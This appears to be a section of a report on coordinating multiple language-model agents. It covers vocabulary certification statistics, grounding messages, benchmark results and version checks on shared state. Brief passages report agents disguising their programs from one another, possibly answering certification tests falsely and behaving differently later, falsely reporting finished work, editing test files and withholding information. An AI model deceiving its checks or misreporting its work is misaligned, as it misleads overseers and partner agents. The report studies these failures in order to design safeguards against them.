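The method draws on *Word and Object* (1960), in which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine studied a word's meaning through the observable events that prompt a speaker to accept or reject it. It therefore doesn't matter how each agent represents "high-risk" internally. The procedure compares only their answers:

1. Choose a sample of events that both agents can examine, such as past cases, and give each event a fixed identifier.
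2. Ask each agent whether the term applies to each event. The agent can assent, dissent or stay neutral.
3. Record every verdict in a log that nobody can alter later, so that outsiders can check the result.
4. Count the comparisons $k$, which are the events where neither agent stayed neutral, and the contradictions $c$, where one assented and the other dissented.
5. Calculate an upper bound $u$ on the true contradiction rate, at a chosen level of confidence.
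6. Certify the term if $u$ is within the chosen limit and coverage is high enough.

*Coverage* is $k$ divided by the number of events on which at least one agent took a side. Requiring a minimum coverage excludes terms on which the two agents rarely both take a side.

The agents then use only certified terms for decisions they have to agree on. They can still use other terms for exploration and low-stakes messages. If "high-risk" fails the test, the policy agent has to describe the cases it wants using certified terms.

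### How many comparisons it takes

A sample can make two agents look more alike than they are, so the procedure uses the Wilson upper bound, which allows for luck in the sample:

$$u = \frac{c + z^2/2 + z\sqrt{c\,(k-c)/k + z^2/4}}{k + z^2}$$

Here $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose the company accepts contradictions in at most 5% of comparisons. With no contradictions, the formula reduces to $z^2/(k+z^2)$, which falls below 5% at 52 comparisons. Two contradictions in 100 comparisons give a bound of about 5.9%, so the term fails even though the observed rate is 2%. Two in 150 give a bound of about 3.9%, so the term passes.

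This table gives the smallest number of comparisons with which a term can pass, under the Wilson bound and under an exact calculation from the binomial distribution:

| Contradictions | Wilson bound | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 153 |

Short tests reject many acceptable terms. If two agents' true contradiction rate is 2%, they have only a 35% chance of completing 52 comparisons without a contradiction. Under the Wilson bound, their chance of passing rises to about 65% with 150 comparisons and 85% with 300.

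It makes sense to test an agent against itself first, because some models answer the same prompt inconsistently. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same verdict 97.5–98.8% of the time when given an identical prompt a few weeks later, while a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. Two copies of a model that inconsistent would probably fail a 5% limit on every term.

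### What a certificate guarantees

Schoenegger and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem: if a term is certified at 95% confidence, its true contradiction rate is within the limit with at least 95% probability. This claim is slightly too strong for two reasons.

The Wilson bound is approximate. If the true contradiction rate is just above 5%, the agents will complete 52 comparisons without a contradiction about 7% of the time, not 5%. Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, found that one-sided Wilson bounds are too lax at some true rates and too cautious at others. The exact method never falls below its stated confidence, though it is often too cautious. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for small yes-or-no samples, but it considers two-sided intervals, where errors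 at one end can offset errors at the other. The shortfall is small, and if there are no contradictions, seven more comparisons remove it.

The theorem also wrongly equates the share of bad terms that pass with the share of passing terms that are bad. Suppose a company tests 100 terms, and agents contradict each other just over 5% of the time on 90 of them and 2% of the time on the other 10. If a term must go through 59 comparisons without a contradiction to pass, about four of the bad terms and three of the good ones will pass, so more than half of the certified terms will be over the 5% limit. They will be only just over it, however, and a term on which agents contradict each other 20% of the time has almost no chance of passing.

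The more terms the company tests, the more likely it is to pass a bad one. If ten terms are all just above the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Retesting one bad term on new samples until it passes carries the same risk. To keep the overall risk for ten terms at 5%, the company can allow each a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, which requires 104 comparisons per term without a contradiction.

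A decision may also depend on several terms, and small disagreements about them add up. Agreement on single words doesn't ensure agreement on phrases. As Schoenegger and colleagues point out, two agents may pass separate tests for "high" and "risk" but differ on "high-risk", so the company should test the whole phrase. A word like "sensitive" can also mean different things in medicine and politics, so a sample from only one field won't reveal a difference in the other.

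A low contradiction rate can hide serious disagreement about a rare category. Suppose the policy agent considers 40 of 1,000 cases high-risk and the execution agent considers only 10 of those 40 high-risk. They contradict each other on 30 cases, or 3%, and the upper bound is about 4%, so the term passes. Yet the execution agent will miss three quarters of the cases that the policy agent considers high-risk, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.39. The company should therefore also calculate the contradiction rate for just the cases that at least one agent considers high-risk, which is 75% in this example.

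Neutral verdicts can hide disagreement too, because the procedure doesn't count a contradiction when one agent assents and the other stays neutral. Schoenegger and colleagues set the minimum coverage at 10% in their simulations, so a term could pass with 52 comparisons even if only one agent took a side on another 468 events. An execution agent that is neutral about a case probably won't flag it, so a term like "high-risk" needs a much higher minimum.

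Finally, the guarantee assumes that agents apply the term at work as they did in the test. Schoenegger and colleagues considered deliberate deception probably beyond the models of the time, because an agent would have to recognise the test, answer falsely throughout and switch back later. That assumption is weak now, since agents in Anthropic's migration experiment disguised their programs from one another. Even an honest agent may apply a term differently when it acts than when it answers questions about it. Where possible, the test should therefore use actions as verdicts. For example, each agent could do its normal job on a copy of the records while software records which accounts it archives.

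### Simulations and a test on language models

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour terms. Each run used 400 events for certification and another 600 to measure disagreement afterwards. To imitate ordinary inconsistency, the simulation turned 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest. The limit was 5%, with 95% confidence:

| Simulated agents | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
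|---|---|---|---|
| Same meanings | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different meanings for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

For agents with random meanings, disagreement fell by 96% to 1.8%, but that figure comes from only five of the 100 runs, because the other 95 certified no terms. Certifying nothing is the right result for agents that share no meanings, although it leaves them with no certified terms to use with each other on important matters. Even agents with the same meanings lost more than a third of their vocabulary to noise.

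To test real models, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 150 examples each, with different labels so that the copies would apply six content-moderation terms differently. They used 120 posts and similar scenarios for certification and set the limit at 6%. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 new scenarios, the copies disagreed 5.3% of the time across all six terms and 2.6% across the two certified ones.

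This shows that the procedure can run on language models, but gives little evidence of how well it works. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% probably reflects only two or three contradictions. The moderators also lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which are the words they would need most. Before they could call anything harmful, someone would still have to define the word better and test it again.

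### When a term changes its meaning

A certificate describes the agents on the day of the test, and a model update can change how an agent applies a term even if the definition stays the same. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to an AI conference. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of a small sample acceptable, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated 12% of the same papers acceptable. On a random sample of 183 papers, the acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Opus. Chance doesn't explain such gaps, because repeating the small test changed only one verdict per model.

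The two versions still ranked papers similarly. On another 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. So they differed mainly in how good a paper had to be for them to accept it, just as two agents may agree that one case is riskier than another but disagree about where "high-risk" begins. Opus 5.5 also found more faults, so the threshold wasn't the only change. Telling both models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't help, and the gap on the small sample was then 79 points.

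A fixed correction won't solve this either. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, all five model updates changed how severely the models marked. Some updates made them stricter and others more lenient, even within one model family. A company also can't rely on version names to decide when to retest, since *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that a model's behaviour changed while its recorded name stayed the same.

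Schoenegger and colleagues propose *recertification*: repeating the test at intervals on recent events and withdrawing any term that no longer passes. In their simulation, one agent's use of a term changed partway through. Without retesting, average disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. This was still below 5%, so a company that monitored only the average might have missed the problem. Recertification removed the term and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but it reduced the average number of certified terms from 4.4 to 3.5.

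*Renegotiation* can restore a term. The agent that has given fewer yes-or-no verdicts on the term adopts the other agent's reading, and both retake the test on new events. In the simulation, this brought the vocabulary back to 4.0 terms. The rule is crude, as Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge when they call renegotiation a sketch. An agent may have given more verdicts because it is less careful about doubtful cases. In a company, the manager who gave the instruction should choose the reading.

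Comparing two agents only with each other has a further weakness. If the company upgrades both from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on the same day, they may agree as closely as before while both apply "acceptable" far more strictly. The certificate would be renewed without anyone noticing. To catch this, each agent's new verdicts need comparing with its old ones. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure of drift between versions $t$ and $t+1$ of a system:

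$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering or passing the request to a person. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies cases to inspect. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a new one. The fixed set shows what the update changed, and the new set can reveal problems with kinds of cases missing from the fixed set.

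### When both agents agree and are wrong

The certification method measures agreement, so two agents that share the wrong reading of "high-risk" will pass. Agreement is a weak sign that an answer is right, even among repeated answers from a single model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so that rate is out of date.

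Agents can also adapt to one another until their working interpretation of a task no longer matches what their principal meant, even though each reasons sensibly from what it has seen. Reid and colleagues call this *shared-understanding drift*. Renegotiation could contribute to it, because one agent adopts the other's reading and the test then shows that they agree, even if that reading is wrong.

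The manager can remedy this by judging the same sample, so that each agent can be tested against the manager's verdicts. At half a minute per case, judging 59 cases takes about half an hour. Testing against the manager also limits disagreement between agents, since two agents that each differ from the manager on at most 5% of yes-or-no verdicts can differ from each other on at most 10%. Ten agents need only ten such tests, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

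For some terms, people don't agree on the right reading either. Majumdar and colleagues had two of their team judge which model had made the better decision on disputed posts, and the two judges' agreement had a kappa of only 0.27. For posts that one model called rude and the other accepted, they preferred the same decision just 40% of the time. For a term like "rude", the company has to choose whose judgments to use as the standard before it can test whether an agent is right.

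## Messages between agents while they work

Even when agents pass a vocabulary test before a job starts, new issues can come up during it. The manager might shorten the cutoff from a year to six months, or the archiving agent might find accounts whose only recent activity is a refund. The other agents need to know, but they may not interpret a message about it as the sender meant.

In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people in conversation make sure they understand each other. People build *common ground*, the information that each takes the other to share, and they treat something as understood only after evidence that it was. The evidence only has to be good enough for the purpose, so a nod is enough for a lunch invitation but probably not for an order to remove 4,000 accounts. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which one person asks a question, the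 other answers, and the first acknowledges the answer. It cites research in which language models took far fewer of these steps than people do and tended to carry on as if common ground already existed.

For agents, this suggests four practices to try:

| Moment | Message without evidence | Message with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a task | "Understood, I'll archive the inactive accounts." | "I'll archive accounts with no login or payment for 365 days. Of the four samples, that means only the one last used 400 days ago." |
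| Making an assumption | "I'll use my judgement on refunds." | "I'm assuming a refund isn't a payment. This affects 31 accounts, which I'll leave alone until you answer." |
| Hearing of a change | "Noted." | "The cutoff is now 180 days, in version 3. My list grows from 3,912 accounts to 5,240." |
| Finishing | "All done." | "I archived 5,240 accounts under version 3. They are listed in archived.csv, and 31 are waiting for an answer." |

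The first practice is a *read-back*, in which the receiver repeats an instruction so that the sender can correct any misunderstanding, as pilots do with air traffic control. A paraphrase can seem correct even when the two agents are using different cutoffs, a problem that also affects the plans agents write before a job. A read-back should therefore include sample records or counts.

### Two halves of a maze

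In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested how well 32 models establish common ground without a prescribed message format. Two copies of a model each saw a small maze with about half the cells hidden. Together they had the whole map, and they had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse this way than when one copy saw the full maze. Combining two partial maps is harder than reading a complete one, so the researchers also gave both partial maps to a single agent. Only about a third of the models did significantly worse with two partial maps than with the full maze, so most of the drop in performance came from working with a partner.

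In one failed run, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row then column without saying so, and its partner read them as column then row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch wasn't obvious at first. An agent that repeats a convention back to confirm it should therefore use an example whose meaning depends on the convention, such as (1,2).

The opening message strongly affected how well the agents did. OpenAI's o3 began by defining the coordinates, stating the starting position, asking for the missing cells and proposing next steps, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only the symbols on the map. On a scale where 1 is a complete route, the pair averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Two copies of a weaker model also did substantially better when o3 wrote only the opening message. Bringing o3 in later helped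 less the longer the copies had been talking, probably because o3 imitated the style of the conversation it joined.

### Two features in one codebase

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, ran a more realistic test, with 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each adds a different feature. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy and can't see its partner's, though either can send a message at any time. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features alone. These are the success rates:

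| Model | One agent | Two agents, messages | Two agents, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Khatua and colleagues report that with the two leading models, agents working together succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

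Messages reduced merge conflicts. With Git's ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. The evaluation then tried to repair failed merges, first by keeping both agents' lines and then with a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. These repairs turned more failures into successes among pairs that hadn't communicated, so the advantage disappeared. A team without such tools might therefore benefit from messages, though it would still do much worse than one agent.

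In one failure, two agents were adding options to a function that groups items in a list. They exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values. The agent responsible for it said the default should be "False", but its partner later reported the default as "True", and neither noticed the discrepancy. A sentence confirming the value would probably have prevented the failure.

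Khatua and colleagues call agreement about where to edit *spatial coordination* and agreement about what the code should do *semantic coordination*. They conclude that agents are much better at spatial coordination. Their prompt may have contributed to this difference, since it told agents to divide files by exact line ranges and never asked them to agree on values. In the accounts example, the equivalent would be agents dividing up the customer numbers without discussing the cutoff.

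### Why the pairs failed

The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each to one of three causes.

The most common problem, at 42%, was an agent's wrong belief about its partner. In one run, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where it would insert the related code. Both plans were clear, but the first agent then worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed.

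Broken commitments accounted for 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 that would run before anything else, and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't look at the first agent's copy of the code.

Poor messages accounted for the remaining 26%. One agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer, so both agents continued on their own assumptions. Other agents flooded the channel with near-identical status updates or made false claims about their code.

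Khatua and colleagues suggest that wrong beliefs may partly come from training. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't verify, but an agent working on a separate copy has to rely on exactly such claims. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, asking agents to trust one another more would be a poor remedy, given how many reports were false. It would be better for an agent to paste the changed lines into its message, so that the partner has something to check. (Even a perfect message about a completed change may come too late, which is a reason to check combined work before it takes effect.)

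### Results with newer models

*Relic* compares one agent with two on 47 of these tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26, while two agents in the benchmark's standard arrangement solved 13, so pairs of this newer model still succeeded half as often. Two agents under Relic's own arrangement solved 28, far more than the standard pair, but their two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance. On 469 tasks from the full benchmark, Relic reached 79%, while the strongest published result for two equal partners was 59%. The original rates include tasks that this comparison excluded as broken, so the figures don't measure progress exactly.

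Models also differ in whether they share information. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents that could write to and read from a common store. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 valid trials and the much smaller GPT-5 nano in 45 of 49, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50. The agents differed mainly in whether they wrote anything to the store, but also in whether they checked it again after their partner had written. A company can have its harness handle both steps by posting every change to the store and adding new entries to each agent's context before its next action.

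A shared channel doesn't help if an agent withholds useful information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, several models withheld information they could have shared without any downside to themselves, even though they understood the task. Explicit instructions for exchanging information helped models that had trouble carrying out the task, while small rewards for sending information helped those that withheld it.

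Communication generally improved coordination in *CoCoBench* (2026), where models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol direct agents in a simulated physical environment. But it only partly made up for the lack of a central view of what every agent could see. Average success fell from 49% with two agents to 43% with four.

### What agents know about their partners

*CollabSim* tried to measure common ground directly. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did tasks that psychologists and other researchers had designed for human groups. After every action, the software asked each agent about the current situation, its partner's aims and its own plan. It then scored how similar the agents' answers were, with 1 as the maximum:

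| Task | Situation | Partner's aims | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in a private or a shared fund | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Choosing a candidate from scattered facts | 0.912 | 0.856 | 0.889 |
| Trading shapes to fill orders | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.868 |
| Describing and drawing a route | 0.840 | 0.787 | 0.764 |

Agents agreed more about the situation than about a partner's aims in all four tasks, though the difference was negligible in the investment task.

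The measure compares the answers as text, so similar wording would score highly even if the agents used different cutoffs. Also, when two agents are asked about their partners' aims, each answers about a different agent. In the route task, one agent describes a route and the other draws it, so correct answers should differ. The lower scores for partners' aims may therefore overstate how badly agents understood one another.

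In the route task, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 when the agent describing the route could see the drawing as it developed. Llama 4 and Claude also improved, while Qwen3.6 got worse. A partner's work is stronger evidence of understanding than a message saying "OK", so agents should probably look at each other's work when they can.

### Whether read-back works

No published experiment appears to have tested plain read-back between language-model agents. In the closest study, *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested forced confirmation. They split 32 kinds of puzzle between two copies of a model and compared the pair with a single agent that had all the information. A single agent given both halves achieved 93–99% of the score of one given the merged puzzle. Pairs did much worse, so most of the loss came from the exchange between agents.

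The researchers then added four rules to the agents' instructions:

1. Give the source of every figure, and mark assumptions as assumptions.
2. Ask the partner a specific question before making claims about something the partner may know better.
3. Before proposing an answer, write out the combined facts from both sides.
4. Before either agent finishes, the other has to redo the work. "I agree" or "confirmed" without a recalculation doesn't count.

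With all four rules, the agents recovered 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). Without the fourth rule, recalculation, they recovered about 10%, and the interval included zero. Recalculation therefore seems to have been the most useful rule overall, although the intervals overlap and other rules mattered more on some kinds of puzzle.

In one run without the rules, an agent drew a combined map with a wall at position (3,4), wrote just below the map that the same position was open, and declared the task finished. A partner that had checked the route step by step would have found the contradiction.

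A read-back shows how the receiver understood the instruction, and a recalculation also tests the sender's result. If the archiving agent reports 5,240 inactive accounts, its partner should run its own count from the written definition. The second count will reveal a different cutoff or a faulty query, but not a misreading that both agents share.

Software can also require something like a read-back. In Zhu and colleagues' Minecraft system, an agent's proposal becomes a commitment only when its partner accepts that specific proposal or submits a matching one. A matching proposal is better evidence of understanding than an acceptance, because the partner has to spell out the plan rather than just agree to it.

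### What to put in a message, and when to send it

When agents pass on messages, they often leave out any uncertainty. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of simulated business teams, 137 of 146 summaries at the first handoff omitted the uncertainty a manager had expressed, while hardly any changed the scope of the task. The next agent then has no reason to ask about what the manager was unsure of.

A requirement can also stay in the text but no longer read as mandatory. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewer notes that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The handoff mentions the approval only as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. An agent should therefore copy a requirement word for word and say what has to happen before the work can continue.

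Sending only a preferred action can also hide information that the partner needs. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who have to choose between two actions. Suppose Alice's first clue favours one action by 20 percentage points. Bob's clue may count against it by 15 points, which isn't enough to change his choice, so he names the same action as Alice. She then can't tell that he had any evidence against it. Her second clue, which she can interpret only if she knows Bob's, would count against the action by another 10 points. The combined evidence is

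$$20 - 15 - 10 = -5$$

so they should choose the other action, but they never find out. With clues of these sizes, agents that name only actions choose wrongly, given their combined evidence, in a quarter of cases. If they exchange exact probabilities, each message carries the evidence so far and they reach the right choice.

Real models' probabilities are less reliable. When Shi and colleagues asked language models to state their confidence while solving split mazes, the models often did no better than when they only named an action. Adjusting the probabilities to match how often the models had been right consistently improved the results. A company that hasn't measured how often its agents are right would probably do better to have them give their evidence instead, as in "I'd archive this account, but only because I'm not counting last month's refund."

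In *CooperBench*, 29% of agent pairs that shared a plan in their first message had merge conflicts, compared with 52% of pairs that didn't. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. These are correlations, and agents that plan early may just be better at the work, but the relationship held at nearly every level of difficulty. Pairs with conflicts asked relatively more questions, which Khatua and colleagues interpret as a symptom of trouble rather than its cause.

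For the accounts, this suggests that agents should exchange definitions and plans before the first change. If the cutoff changes, any agent about to archive or delete should stop until it has confirmed the new version. Agents should wait for a task's completion report before starting work that depends on that task. They should also keep the current state in a shared record, because they may lose a conversation when they restart. *Loop Engineering* (2026) recommends tying each review to a particular version and treating completion as a set of claims with evidence. It reserves discussion for cases where agents have to negotiate.

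### The cost of talking, and the risk of agreeing too soon

Agents in *CooperBench* spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. The four rules that Sun and colleagues tested increased the text per run by 43%, even though the agents took fewer turns. Long conversations are especially expensive because a model normally has to process all the earlier messages again at every turn. With $T$ turns and an average of $K$ tokens per message, the agents together process about

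$$\frac{K\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens of earlier messages. At 200 tokens per message, ten turns require 9,000 tokens and fifty turns require 245,000, or 27 times as many. (Providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, which reduces the difference in price.)

More turns may not improve understanding either. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of models a fixed number of tokens to use over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. In most of the games, performance stayed flat or fell as the number of turns rose, even though each player had more chances to respond to the other. When one player had to identify a photograph from the other's description, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, so it often stopped before checking its answer. People did about as well as the models while using fewer tokens. A few complete messages therefore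 seem better than a running chat, with further discussion only when a read-back reveals a disagreement.

Discussion can also lead agents to agree on something wrong, as in the failed debates described earlier. In one *CollabSim* task, three agents choose a candidate when the facts they all know favour the wrong one. Each agent also has facts that the others lack, and they can find the best choice only by pooling these. The researchers told some agents to maintain common ground and keep track of what their teammates knew. When messages were limited to 15 words, this instruction reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 from 100% to 0%. Every accuracy reported for this task is a multiple of one third, so the figures may come from very few runs. In the logs, some agents treated the instruction as a reason to be polite and settled on an early consensus without drawing out one another's facts,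 which may explain the drop.

Telling agents to seek evidence is therefore more promising than telling them to seek agreement, which may do harm. Each agent should write down its interpretation and the relevant facts it has before it sees anyone else's, so that any differences are recorded before the agents start deferring to one another. The manager can then settle any disagreement about a definition.

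## Checking combined work before it takes effect

Two agents can agree on their terms and confirm every message, yet still make changes that fail when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example with two coding agents working on a service that reads prices from a database.

One agent adds a cache of prices the service has already looked up. It also changes the existing update function to remove the old price from the cache whenever a price changes. The other agent starts from the original code and adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. In the combined code, if the service looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next query still returns 100 because the bulk update doesn't remove the old price from the cache.

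Each change works alone, and Git merges the two without reporting a conflict. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* distinguishes three kinds of conflict between code changes. In a textual conflict, version control can't combine the edits. This is the only kind that a clean merge rules out. In a build conflict, the edits merge but the result doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the result compiles but the changes rest on contradictory assumptions, as in the price service.

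### Counting failures that appear only in combination

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark, STALE, to measure such failures. They run the same tests, covering both tasks, on each change alone and then on the two combined. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the tests that fail with each change alone, and $F_{AB}$ are those that fail with both, the measure is

$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|$$

This counts the tests that pass with either change alone and fail with both.

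The researchers' first counts of interference were far too high. They had tested each change alone only on its own task, but tested the combination on both tasks. A change that broke the other task's test by itself therefore seemed to cause a failure only in combination. Some agents had also edited the test files, which could stop the intended tests from running consistently. When the researchers discarded those edits and ran every test in every condition, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

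After this correction, they found one case of interference in 834 runs on 417 pairs of reviewed changes to Django, a web framework. They also built harder tasks from 12 of Django's helper functions. In each task, a script renamed the helper, added a required argument or changed what it returned, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that called the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When GPT-5.5 first received an accurate message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded. In some of the other runs, it edited the helper too, which caused a textual conflict.

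Neither rate estimates how often this happens in everyday work. Developers and reviewers had probably made the Django changes compatible before accepting them, and the researchers excluded pairs that didn't merge cleanly. In the constructed tasks, the script always broke a function that the agent had to call. A realistic estimate would need records of parallel work from before review. The 82% is probably optimistic because the message described a finished change, and agents working at the same time can usually describe only their plans.

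Tests of combined work also find only the failures that someone thought to test for. In the price service, a test that makes a bulk update and then reads the price once would pass, because the cache is still empty. To catch the failure, the test has to read the price, update it in bulk and read it again. Neither agent has a reason to write that test, because one doesn't know about the bulk update and the other doesn't know about the cache. Someone who has seen both changes should write the tests of the combined work.

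For the accounts, such a test could use a copy of the database. It would simulate an email to the owner of an inactive account, add a login the next day, run the archiving step two weeks later and check that the account is still live.

### Contradictions in combined reports

Agents that only gather information can also produce inconsistent results, which ordinary software tests won't reveal. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures, such as two revenue totals for one company, in the documents for 11 tasks. The agents had to write reports on possible problems. A lead agent that had to delegate all the reading flagged 13.2% of the conflicts, while an agent working alone flagged 16.2%. Yet the agents doing the reading had together found both figures 68.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the single agent.

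The team outperformed a single agent only when one of its members had read both conflicting figures. It flagged 34.2% of those conflicts, compared with 22.5% for the single agent. When different members had read the two figures, the team flagged 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%. Agents often left out a figure that looked unremarkable without the other, and they reported both figures for only about a third of the pairs they had collectively read.

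It would be safer for every agent to hand over its key figures in a fixed format, with their sources and definitions, so that software can compare them. If two agents reported different counts of inactive accounts, the software would stop the job before the lead agent wrote its summary. A better summary may not solve the problem, because an agent that has received only one figure can't detect that another agent has a different one.

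### Version checks on shared state

A company can merge and test code before using it, but it can't always copy a live system for testing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a failure in a live cluster of machines running several services. One agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software. The other had to make a trial copy of one service, using the same software version as the original.

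The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed. The copying agent then read the faulty version and created the copy before the repair agent fixed the original. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version and would have started serving users at the next release.

If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version. Database engineers call a result *serializable* if it matches what the same operations would have produced if run one at a time in some order, and this result wasn't serializable. The error occurred because each agent relied on information the other was about to change. Giving them separate things to change wouldn't have helped, since they never changed the same thing.

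A *version check* can catch this when an agent tries to make a change:

1. The harness gives every shared item a version number and raises it with each change.
2. When an agent reads an item, the harness records the version it saw.
3. When the agent proposes a change, the harness compares the recorded version of everything the agent relied on with the current version.
4. If they all match, the harness makes the change. If any differ, it refuses and shows the agent the current contents.

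If agent $i$ has read the items in $S_i$, its change is allowed only if

$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every item } g \in S_i$$

In the example, creating the copy would have changed the list of services. The harness would then have refused the repair agent's changes until the agent read the new list, which included the copy.

Heng proves that these checks give the same result as having the agents take turns, provided that the harness records everything each agent relied on and that nothing else can change between the check and the write. The AWS outage described earlier shows what can happen when there is a delay between the check and the write.

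Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, tested version checks on teams of four coding agents sharing one folder. Their system, STORM, tells an agent whose change it refuses what has changed, and briefly reserves the file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. These are the average shares of tests passed across 16 code libraries:

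| Model | One agent | Team with separate copies, merged later | Team with version checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat merging separate copies with all three models. It beat a single agent only with Sonnet, although it did so with every model when larger libraries counted for more. STORM's agents also left comments explaining the purpose of their code, so version checks may not account for the whole gain.

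### What a version check misses and what it wrongly blocks

A version check depends on how well the harness records what an agent has read. In *S-Bus* (2026), software that reconstructed this record observed only 26.1% of reads on one set of tasks. No check applies when an agent passes on old information without changing anything itself. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports this in 3 of 100 sessions in which agents handled support tickets. One agent wrote a ticket twice, and another read the earlier text and passed on its conclusion.

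A company also shouldn't rely on the agent to remember which version it read. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had small models propose actions such as deleting files or granting access, then changed the underlying records before the actions took effect. When the harness used the version number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. Models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and that number could match the new version by chance. When the harness kept the number itself, no decisions led to unsafe changes under the same conditions.

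Version checks also block safe actions, because any edit to a customer's record raises its version, whether the edit adds a login or corrects the spelling of a street. In a scripted test on a real database, Zheng and colleagues found that version checks blocked 80% of actions that were still safe. A check of the relevant facts, such as whether the account is still inactive, blocked none of them.

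Checking only the relevant facts has a different weakness, which is that it misses any fact nobody thought to list. The researchers tried five dangers that their rules didn't mention, and this check let all five through. The version check stopped the three that changed the record being checked but missed the two that changed other records. In the accounts case, a new legal dispute might appear in the legal department's database without changing the customer's record, so the harness has to check that database too and block new disputes while it archives the account.

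The information in a refusal also affects whether models retry. In a test where repeating the action was never safe, models tried again 48.2% of the time when the harness reported only a version change and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 1.6% when the harness showed them the current record and named the failed condition. "Refused: this customer logged in today" is therefore a much better message than "version conflict".

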